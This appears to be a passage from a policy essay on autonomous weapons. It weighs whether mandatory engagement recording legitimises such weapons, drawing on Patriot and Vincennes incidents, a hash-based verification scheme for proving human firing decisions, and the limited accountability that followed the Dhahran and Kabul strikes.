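The control claim is a good reason not to count a recorder as human control, but not a reason to omit the recorder. It also affects where a recording duty belongs in a treaty. Stop Killer Robots suggested restoring traceability to the part of the draft that also required human judgement and control. The proposal from Utrecht University and its partner institute put operational logs in the paragraph on investigations, where a government would find it harder to present them as control.

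### How air defence crews lost control

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, give the most detailed evidence that armed forces can keep a human in place while human control disappears. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined accidents involving four of them. They argue that operators have gone from controlling these systems to supervising them, and that armed forces have come to accept this smaller role as appropriate. The new standard developed through software updates and routine use, without any government announcing it, and this process began long before diplomats started discussing human control.

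One of the systems is the American Patriot. In automatic mode, the crew sets it to "ready", and it can then fire unless they intervene, usually within a few seconds. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign.

The Tornado's crew died partly because the software classified their jet as a radar-homing missile. Its criteria covered many such missiles worldwide, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The army knew that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but had not made this clear to operators. It had also grown so confident in the automatic mode that it cut their training. The officer who made the decision to fire was 22 and had just finished training. The operators had about a minute to act, and their instructors had taught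 them to trust the system.

Since 1987, American law has barred missile defence systems such as the Patriot from using lethal force without an "affirmative human decision", but nobody defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, concluded that armed forces could satisfy the law with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". An event recorder would have made compliance easier to prove, because its log would have contained an officer's identity, a time and a decision to fire, all of which could have been accurate even if the officer had exercised little control.

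The Patriot also shows how official data can create undeserved confidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials credited it with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles launched at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those launched at Israel. A congressional report put its success rate below 9%. The figures differed partly because officials counted an intercept as successful if the Patriot exploded within lethal range of the Scud, even if the Scud wasn't destroyed. Bode and Watts believe that the system's publicised success led the army to use automatic mode again in 2003. This supports the pressure claim, since officials used engagement data to make a weapon look better than it was. But congressional investigators also needed evidence from those engagements to dispute the figures.

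Bode and Watts make a strong case that the operator's role shrank. Their claim that states now regard the smaller role as appropriate is harder to test, because they infer an unspoken norm from what armed forces do and what they leave unquestioned. They also concentrate on accidents, so their study cannot establish how often supervision works. No recording duty caused the change they describe, so the study is evidence about what can happen to a vague requirement for human involvement, and only indirectly about records.

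### Who gets the blame

A person with little control over a system may still be blamed when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person, usually the nearest operator, a moral crumple zone, because they absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This supports the pressure claim, because the public has little reason to demand restrictions on a weapon that never seems to be at fault.

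Two of Elish's cases involved good recordings. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and one pilot had pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The aircraft's design made recovery harder because the stall warning stopped when the stall became extreme and started again whenever a pilot began to correct it.

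After searchers found the flight recorders in 2011, French investigators used them to trace the accident to a combination of frozen sensors, poor feedback from the aircraft, inadequate training and crew mistakes. American news outlets still focused on the pilots. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. The public account was unfair even though the recorders had enabled experts to explain the crash.

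The other case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, television channels and websites were replaying a video from inside the car that showed the safety driver looking down, then looking up and gasping. Coverage turned to her conduct, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The driver may also have been distracted, but the software failures took weeks to analyse, while anyone could understand the video in seconds.

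Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that operators are most at risk of blame when the public sees part of a record before investigators have analysed the rest.

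Autonomous weapons could make this problem worse, because often only the ground station's records survive an attack in which signals were jammed. Investigators would then have a detailed record of what the operator did but almost no data about the weapon. They should not treat the missing data as evidence that the weapon worked.

Elish mainly studied American media coverage, not court judgments. She argues that public perceptions can influence official reports and the law, but her cases do not show how often that happens. Records can clear operators or expose them to blame, depending on which data survive and who releases the data first.

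### When a safeguard becomes a reason to permit

The best support for the permission and pressure claims comes from civilian government. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws and policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies such as courts and welfare agencies. Research suggests that people oversee algorithms badly. They often defer to wrong advice, and they tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Police officers in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Green concludes that oversight rules create a false sense of security, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms with less scrutiny and blame frontline staff for the results.

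Green's clearest example is a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to be arrested again. The court was worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate, biased and incompatible with due process, but it still let judges consult the scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. This safeguard settled the court's serious doubts without improving the program. Green argues that the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to use at all.

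Green adds that even effective human oversight would legitimise some algorithms. Suppose a city's police use facial recognition, and well-trained officers catch every false match. People who oppose the technology because of its errors would no longer have grounds to object, and those who consider such surveillance unjust in principle would find it harder to win support. Similarly, a perfect recorder could satisfy critics who worry that nobody can investigate a strike, leaving fewer allies for those who think machines should never select people as targets.

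The comparison between human oversight and event recording has limits. A court can plausibly treat oversight as a reason to allow a tool because oversight is supposed to prevent bad decisions. A recorder is a much weaker reason to allow a weapon, since it is supposed to provide evidence after the damage is done. Green also relies on policy documents, court judgments and officials' statements to show that people use oversight to justify algorithms, but he does not measure whether oversight rules caused agencies to adopt more algorithms.

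Green objects to letting a safeguard replace the decision about whether to use the technology, but he does not oppose recording. He wants governments to ban some uses outright and to make agencies justify any others in advance, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and with public approval. Agencies would then have to track how their staff use the algorithm, including when they override it.

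That distinction also helps to narrow the permission claim, which would otherwise rule out too much. *Meaningful Human Control* (2022) argues that human control and autonomous weapons are compatible, and that the campaigners' own standard "might even enable LAWS use". If every condition on a weapon's use amounts to permission, then so does requiring meaningful human control, and only a total ban would escape the objection. Critics of recording need the more modest claim that a condition is harmful if governments accept it instead of one that would address the main problem.

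### Three replies

Supporters of mandatory recording can reply that armed forces are deploying these weapons anyway. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that armed forces already use loitering munitions with AI target recognition. People usually approve the attacks, but some of these munitions appear able to strike without approval. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that diplomats will keep talking until 2028. Without a recording duty, armed forces would use the same weapons and leave less evidence.

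This reply answers much of the permission claim. Governments are using the weapons without waiting for a recording rule, and a rule can regulate conduct without endorsing it. Under the preamble to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, nothing in the treaty legitimises aggression, even though the treaty regulates how aggressors fight. States could add a similar sentence to a recording duty, specifying that a complete log is not evidence that a weapon is lawful.

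But widespread deployment is a poor answer to the pressure claim. According to Bode and Watts, routine use is how armed forces came to accept a lower standard of control in air defence, and official logs could make such use look more respectable. Widespread deployment is also irrelevant to the control claim, since an operator who never sees the target doesn't gain control when other countries use similar weapons.

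Another reply is that records can expose missing control. This reply accepts the claim about control and uses it as an argument for recording. In the second invented attack, the log contains no operator input for the munition that fired and records that the operator was attending to something else. The weapon hit a real launcher, so nobody would have complained, and without the log nobody would have learned that supervision had failed. Bode and Watts observe that low standards of control usually escape scrutiny until something goes wrong. They want states to open their current practices to examination, which would be difficult without records of ordinary engagements.

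Records could increase the pressure for restrictions, because campaigners who could prove that operators approve attacks in two seconds would have a better case than they have now. But this depends on who can read the logs. After the Patriot shot down the two friendly aircraft, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory found that the system's designers had automated functions without proper regard for the effect on human performance, and described a "blind faith in technology". The army then arranged training tests intended to secure human control, but did not conduct them as planned, and the training did not change significantly. If only the armed force can read the logs, it can learn that its operators lack control without doing anything about it.

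The best reply to the claim that recording implies permission is to combine the recording duty with prohibitions. The ICRC's approach does this by pairing traceability with bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. In such a treaty, the bans and limits would determine which weapons states may use, and the recording duty would apply only to those. A government could not justify keeping a prohibited weapon by citing its logs. The treaty would also need a separate requirement for human control, because recording what a weapon does does not give people control over it, even when other weapons are banned.

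Joining the rules also answers the pressure claim if states adopt them together. But a recommendation to keep logs would be much easier to agree on than a ban, so states might adopt it first, and opponents of a treaty could then argue that the urgent work was done. The legitimation objection is strongest in this situation, and the history of earlier weapons treaties is a better guide to how likely it is than analogies with courts and aircraft.

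The talks in 2026 provide some evidence against the pressure claim. The United States and Russia both opposed traceability, although we would expect them to have welcomed it if governments saw records as an easy way to make autonomous weapons respectable. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the United States also rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It was therefore not offering records in exchange for weaker language on control. Austria, which defended the traceability clause, was also among the states that pushed for a treaty.

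Support for binding rules also grew while delegates were discussing these safeguards. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating them, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the figure for the midpoint of the November conference. The two counts may use different criteria, however, and a clause in a draft reassures the public less than a safeguard in force. The behaviour of the United States and Russia is also weak evidence of what they would do under pressure. Because the CCW works by consensus, they could block a ban there without offering anything in return. A government that expected a ban to succeed elsewhere would have more reason to offer logs as an alternative.

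## Using records to prove that a human decided

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, outlined a treaty that would use engagement records to enforce a ban. States would give up weapons that select and engage targets autonomously. They could keep remotely operated weapons, such as armed drones with pilots on the ground, but an accountable person would have to choose each target and decide on each attack. The engagement record would prove that someone had done so. Because the records would serve to enforce the ban, a government could not easily offer them as an alternative to it.

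The proposal exempts a few defensive weapons, mainly those that shoot down incoming missiles and shells when people would react too slowly. These would still need human supervision and could never fire at people.

### Why inspectors would check the person instead of the software

A remotely operated drone that already finds and tracks targets may need only a different software setting to attack them by itself. Inspectors would have to read the software to rule this out. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to refuse them access, and adds that the forces could load another version soon after the inspectors left.

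Even full access might not show whether a weapon has an autonomous mode. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They know of no comparable measurement for AI that experts would universally accept. Gubrud and Altmann avoid this problem by looking, after an attack, for evidence that a human made the decision, instead of trying to prove beforehand that the weapon has no autonomous mode.

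### From the console to the inspector

The scheme has six steps:

1. The operator and the responsible commander carry physical keys that hold their identity codes. The weapon does not work without the keys.
2. The console stores the video and data that the operator sees, the commands it receives, and a film of the operator's hands and view of the console.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box" at the console computes a hash of the data from just before and during the commands, and stores it with the time. Anyone may examine the box's hardware and software, hence the name.
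4. The console sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon. That box also detects the shot and stores its time, together with a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the hashes and times. The state keeps the records.
6. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack, the treaty body asks for the record. Its inspectors compute the hash again and compare it with their copy.

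The hash would expose any later change to the record, and the times help check whether the order came before the shot. If the weapon fired at 14:02:05 and the console logged the order at 14:02:07, the order did not cause the shot. This check works only if the weapon's and console's clocks agree closely.

In Altmann's later version, the treaty body can download the hashes remotely and wait some months before asking for a record, so that the data no longer matter to the fighting. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand, and the station would compute both hashes. This is practical but loses some of the benefit of having two boxes, because the same armed force then holds both sets of data in one place.

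Gubrud and Altmann want states to be able to reveal only selected details of an attack. A single hash of the whole record does not allow this, because inspectors need the whole record to recompute it. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, solve the same problem for nuclear inventories. Their program hashes each field separately, along with a secret random value, and then combines the results into one short code. The state can later open one field and prove that it belonged to the original entry. Without the random value, an outsider could work out a yes-or-no field by hashing both answers. For a drone strike, a state could reveal the operator's identity code and the time of the order but withhold the weapon's position.

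Their prototype took about a sixth of a second to seal an entry. An inspecting state that received 10,000 entries a day for 30 years would need to store only about 22 gigabytes. Producing a further proof that each entry obeys the treaty's rules took about 33 minutes, but a strike audit could omit it. The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed something similar in 1990 for declaring the positions of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

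Perry and Zhukov rely on the accurate warhead inventories that the United States and Russia already keep for their own safety, since a missing warhead is an emergency for its owner. Armed forces have less reason to keep accurate records of their strikes, and may find a missing record convenient.

Gubrud and Altmann also expect that anyone who stole the treaty body's database would find only gibberish. This is true of the hashes, but the recorded times would reveal how often and at what hours a unit attacks. The treaty body would have to protect these times or delay collecting them.

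### A small audit

The 2013 scheme lets inspectors request a record only when they have grounds for suspicion. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) adds a possible quota of routine, random inspections. Random selection makes it possible to calculate how likely inspectors are to find a violation.

Suppose a share f of a state's engagements lacked a human decision, and inspectors draw n engagements at random. Each has a 1 − f chance of having a proper record, so the chance that all n records are proper is about (1 − f)^n, and the chance of finding at least one violation is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. If f is 5% and n is 45, the chance of finding a violation is about 90%.

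| Share of engagements without a human decision | Records needed for a 90% chance of finding one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The total number of engagements hardly affects how informative a sample of records is. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, and 45 records would be about as informative for a force of that size as for one with 1,000 strikes. The audit would take little work, but a clean result would not be very reassuring. If 1% of the strikes lacked a human decision, which would be about 8,200 in Ukraine's case, there would still be a 64% chance that all 45 records showed one.

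The calculation assumes that the state has registered every engagement and that inspectors can recognise a faked decision. If both assumptions hold and 50 of 1,000 engagements lacked a human decision, drawing 45 records has a 90% chance of exposing a violation. That chance falls to 38% if the state leaves 40 of the 50 out of the register. If it leaves out all 50, the chance is zero, however many records the inspectors draw. If the register is complete but inspectors recognise only one fake in five, the chance is 36%.

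The treaty would also have to count a missing record as a failed one until the state explained the loss. Otherwise, the state could hide any of the 45 records it did not want to show by claiming to have lost them.

### Strikes outside the register

A state could keep some weapons off the register or remove their glass boxes. Inspectors would then need evidence from outside the scheme. If witnesses and wreckage establish that a state's drone attacked a village at noon, and the register has no entry for noon, the missing entry is evidence of a violation, whereas under an ordinary recording duty it might only be evidence of poor record-keeping.

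*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) describes what investigators could learn without the state's cooperation. A weapon is probably choosing its own targets if it reacts far faster than a person could, or if it is one of hundreds of drones that adapt to events together. If a wreck has no means of receiving commands, that is strong evidence of autonomy, but the lack of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence against it. But a military drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself, and drones on pre-programmed routes can resemble an autonomous swarm. Investigators would also have to establish whose drone it was, which is difficult when both sides use similar parts.

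A weapon that could not fire without a registered command would be better. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that tamper-resistant hardware on a drone's AI chip might enforce this requirement and prove to other states that it does. They call the idea speculative and ask how to stop an armed force from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one once a war begins. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system to an identified legal person and checking the system's authority when it acts. Their proposal also depends on armed forces leaving the checks in place.

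The scheme conflicts with one of the main military reasons for autonomy, which is that weapons can keep working when their communications are jammed. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes weapons that choose the final target within narrow limits set by people from weapons that become autonomous when they lose contact with their operators. If an operator has already chosen a particular tank and the link fails during the final dive, the console still has a record of the decision. But if the link fails while the weapon is searching, nobody can decide on the target, and Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would require the weapon to hold fire.

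*Meaningful human command* (2023) offers a way around this by having people exercise command through directives they write before deployment. A state could lodge the hash of a directive before launch, so an enemy could not block it by jamming. The hash would prove that a person had set the limits of the mission, but not that anyone had chosen the target. Armed forces that want weapons to search for targets while communications are jammed would prefer a rule that accepted such directives, and it would permit most of the weapons that Gubrud and Altmann want to ban.

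### What a command proves

Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to judge proportionality without relying on target-recognition software. Commanders who lack this information must hold fire. The operator must also take an unmistakable action to start the attack. The hypothetical loitering munition from earlier sections would fail this last requirement in both of its attacks, even the one with the careful operator, because it dives unless someone aborts.

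Even if engineers rebuilt the munition to need a command before attacking, the operator supervising ten munitions could still approve an attack at a glance, and the key, times and hash would all be in order. The film of his hands and screen would be the inspectors' best evidence, since it could show that he was dealing with another munition at the time. But if he had stared at the right image for 15 seconds without thinking about it, the inspectors would see nothing wrong.

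The rule against relying on software is hard to apply literally. Gubrud and Altmann exclude even the preprocessing of raw data, yet a thermal camera has to process its data to produce a picture. A more workable rule would require the picture to justify the attack without any labels or scores from software. Inspectors could test this by showing the stored picture alone to other trained officers. If most of them could not tell whether it showed a rocket launcher or a lorry, the operator probably relied on the software.

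Hurried approval is likely to become more common. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* reports that Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, said a new AI-enabled network had cut the "digital targeting chain" from hours or days to "seconds or minutes". Random audits could at least measure how long operators spend on each decision. A treaty could also set a minimum time, although an operator could let that time pass without thinking about the decision.

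A sincere decision can also rest on false information. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in Minab, where the Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that pointed to out-of-date information in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, which still classified the site as a military compound. The paper adds that the people involved effectively deferred to the software. If an officer approved that strike with the wrong label on the screen, the record could pass every technical check. It would fail only if inspectors also checked whether the officer had enough independent information to decide.

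Existing strike videos rarely show what the operator knew or considered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one Ukrainian submission in which a soldier starts to run, the picture cuts out, and a surveillance drone then films his body. This is good evidence of a hit, but it contains nothing about the operator's decision. Altmann argues that the scheme would be cheap because armed forces already record remote attacks, but they would still have to add the keys, the glass boxes and the film of the operator.

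### States that refuse and groups that never sign

Inspection depends on consent, and states have become less willing to give it. Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

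In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but agreements among many states tended to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons, which is discouraging for a global treaty.

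Miars and colleagues consider deep access and automatic inspections especially important, which favours random audits over requests based on suspicion. A request requires one government to accuse another, which it may prefer not to do, and selecting records by lottery avoids this. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to request such "challenge inspections", but they have never done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

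A ban would still have value if states refused to install glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. Autonomous weapons may be harder to give up because they could be far more useful in war than either. Tefera and colleagues suggest that willing states negotiate without the major powers, as they did for the cluster munitions treaty, which 111 states signed. Members of such a treaty could test the glass boxes in practice, but the United States, Russia and China might never install one.

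The scheme would not cover armed groups. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home, and Rivero argues in the RUSI Journal that mercenaries and criminal networks will recruit drone operators with experience from Ukraine. Inspectors cannot audit a group that keeps no register, but they could still examine wreckage. A state accused of an attack that a group carried out could also use its own records to defend itself.

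### How far this answers the legitimation objection

The claim that recording autonomous attacks implies permitting them mostly does not apply to this scheme. The recorder is part of a weapon that a person controls, and the log must contain a human decision, so a complete log cannot make an autonomous attack lawful. The main exception is defensive weapons, which could fire automatically and still keep records.

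Recording does not create control, so the proposed treaty would require control separately and use the record as evidence that people had exercised it. That record would be much more reliable as proof that someone gave a command than as proof that they understood the target. For example, a glass box recorder on the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 would have produced an authentic record of the decision to fire, even though the decision was poor.

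The political danger remains if states adopt the recorder without the ban. Altmann suggests that armed forces could build confidence by depositing hashes with a trusted intermediary before any treaty exists. This would let engineers test the system and give investigators better evidence, but it would also let a government advertise verified human decisions while remaining free to switch its weapons to autonomous mode.

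## Whether records have led to anyone being held to account

Any plan to record engagements, including Gubrud and Altmann's, assumes that somebody will act on the records. Armed forces have stored radar tracks, video and messages for decades, so past incidents can test this assumption. "Held to account" can refer to three outcomes, none of which guarantees the others: investigators establish the facts, commanders and engineers correct whatever failed, and an authority sanctions the people responsible, with anything from a reprimand to a prison sentence.

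In the best-known incidents, records established the facts very well and sometimes helped to correct systems, but they rarely led to anyone being punished. People chose the targets in most of these cases, so the cases are better evidence of how armed forces treat records than of how autonomous weapons behave.

### Tapes that contradicted a ship's crew

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. While fighting Iranian gunboats, the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, had recorded the aircraft's track on magnetic tape.

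The Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* recounts that defence officials initially described a plane flying much faster than airliners normally do at low altitude. It was also unclear whether the plane had been diving towards the ship. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily until a missile hit it at 13,500 feet. It was flying at about 380 knots, close to an Airbus's normal climbing speed. These findings were very different from what several crew members remembered.

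| | Ship's tapes | What crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles away | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| Missile launch, 10 nautical miles away | 12,950 feet, climbing, 385 knots | 7,000 to 8,000 feet; one recalled 445 knots and a descent |
| Identification signal | Civilian code only | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |

The data also explained some of these errors. One operator had left his identification equipment aimed at Bandar Abbas airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off, so he probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner was at 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The ship's report later that day described an F-14 at 7,800 feet and descending. Without the tapes, the inquiry would have had a false account on which several honest witnesses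 agreed.

The tapes contained less about what people had done. Nobody could extract data from the display system, so the inquiry could not determine what the captain and two other senior officers had done at their consoles. Nor could it establish why one operator had repeatedly reported that the plane was descending. He may have read out the shrinking distance, and his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the navy thought that, under stress, he had unconsciously made the data fit the attack he expected.

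Thirty years later, the navy's chief historian proposed another explanation in *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018). Cox wrote that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier, so that when the captain asked about track 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The inquiry had ruled out one kind of confusion over track numbers, but an entry in its timeline fits Cox's account. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots. The ship later reported nearly the same speed, 445 knots, for the airliner.

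The decisions on discipline did not depend on these uncertainties. Fogarty concluded that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent or culpable, and recommended no disciplinary action. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, agreed about the captain but issued a letter of censure to the officer who advised him on air threats. The officer had passed on shouted reports of a descending fighter without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing. Crist thought the officer's last report might have been pivotal.

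Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the same evidence and thought the altitude report had probably not determined the captain's decision. The plane had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter. He did not consider the officer culpable, and he argued that such a letter was supposed to be private, which the publicity had made impossible. The defence secretary ordered it withdrawn. Cox notes that the captain later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour.

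The only sanction was mild, and public attention became a reason to cancel it. The case also differs from Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator absorbs the blame. Officials attributed the error to the crew but excused them because of stress and lack of time. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

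Fogarty also recommended adding real-time altitude to the captain's large screens, which could not display it, and a way to keep the identification equipment aimed at the selected aircraft. Crowe supported showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and wanted more work on how the displays presented crucial information. These proposals came from comparing the recorded data with what the crew had believed.

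The public version of the report initially left out the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters, according to Cox. Crowe had told a press conference that the ship was in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong.

### A fault that another army's recorders revealed

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery that was supposed to protect the nearby air base had failed to track the missile and so did not fire. Auditors from the General Accounting Office, which works for the US Congress, examined the software and published their findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

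The Patriot's radar detects an object, then predicts where it should appear next and searches only that area. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time. The system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using numbers only 24 binary digits long. One-tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth of a second it counted. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error came to about a third of a second. A missile travelling at 2,000 metres a second, the speed implied by GAO's figures, covers 687 metres in that time.

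| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift in the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero.

American units had little chance of noticing the problem. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided not to attach the available portable ones because they feared that a recorder might unexpectedly shut the system down. This was a reasonable worry about a weapon that protected people from missiles, and it remains one of the better practical objections to event recorders. The one-way data flow that Winfield and colleagues propose for robots would reduce this risk.

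Israeli commanders did use recorders on the batteries they controlled. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the American office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours. The system would stop tracking Scuds at a shift of 50%. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation because they assumed no one else ran a Patriot for so long.

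They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not specify how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

This case is the best example of records helping to correct a weapon, since engineers took only five days to turn the data into a new version. It also shows that a recorder does little by itself. The army already had the data it needed to write a more specific warning, which might have saved the soldiers.

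Congress had asked the auditors about the software fault and its repair, and their report does not assign personal blame. Assigning blame would have required finding out who rejected the portable recorders, who drafted the warning and what each person knew. Radar data would not have helped much with these questions. Meeting minutes and draft messages would have been more useful, which is a reason to archive such documents alongside the engagement records of autonomous weapons.

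The shortage of data also made it harder to settle how many Scuds the Patriot had stopped. The project manager claimed it had succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents cited for this figure did not support it.

### Eight hours of video from Kabul

The team behind a drone strike in Kabul had most of a day to interpret its data, while the Vincennes crew had minutes. On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla, killing Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack using a Corolla.

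Analysts watched Ahmadi's car for eight hours and thought his errands were preparations for an attack. When he loaded water cans, they concluded that he was handling explosives, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. They never found the Corolla that the intelligence reports had described. A child was visible in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody on the strike team noticed.

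From the first afternoon, the military's internal record was more accurate than its public statements. Officials wrongly claimed that explosions after the strike proved that the car had carried a bomb, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". But military analysts had reported within minutes that civilians might have died, and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead, according to a January 2023 New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams.

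Journalists obtained security camera footage suggesting that Ahmadi and a colleague had been loading water that day, then in short supply, and that he had collected a laptop for his employer, as VOA reported. They also interviewed his relatives. After the New York Times published its findings, a senior official still maintained that the car had been a legitimate target, according to Michigan Public (2021). Central Command acknowledged the mistake later that month. The timing suggests that the reporting forced the change, but does not prove it, because Central Command had already been reviewing its own information.

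Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, then led an independent review. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; "CIVCAS" means civilian casualties). It also examined the video and communications that the strike team had used. Said found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new information as support for an existing belief).

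Said also told reporters that no individual's conduct amounted to criminal negligence, and described "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). Two senior commanders reviewed his findings and recommended no discipline, and the defence secretary accepted this. Their recommendations concerned procedures (Baldor, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*, 2021). Said had proposed placing people with each strike team to question its conclusions, and improving checks for children before urgent strikes.

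A complete record can help the people who fired. Lawyers judge an attack by what the attackers reasonably believed at the time, and in this case the recorded communications and the interviews convinced Said that the team sincerely thought the car was a bomb. The video that proved the team wrong was also evidence of how they had been misled. A critic could still object that eight hours is a long time to go without testing a belief, and that the armed forces should not decide whether this was reasonable.

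Few outsiders could check that judgement because the full review is classified. The Pentagon first released video of the strike in January 2022, according to the Associated Press's *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike* (2022). Utrecht University notes that it released only 25 minutes of the eight hours of footage. A year later, the New York Times obtained 66 redacted pages of a separate Central Command investigation through a lawsuit. That investigation was never completed, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

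### More than a thousand assessments

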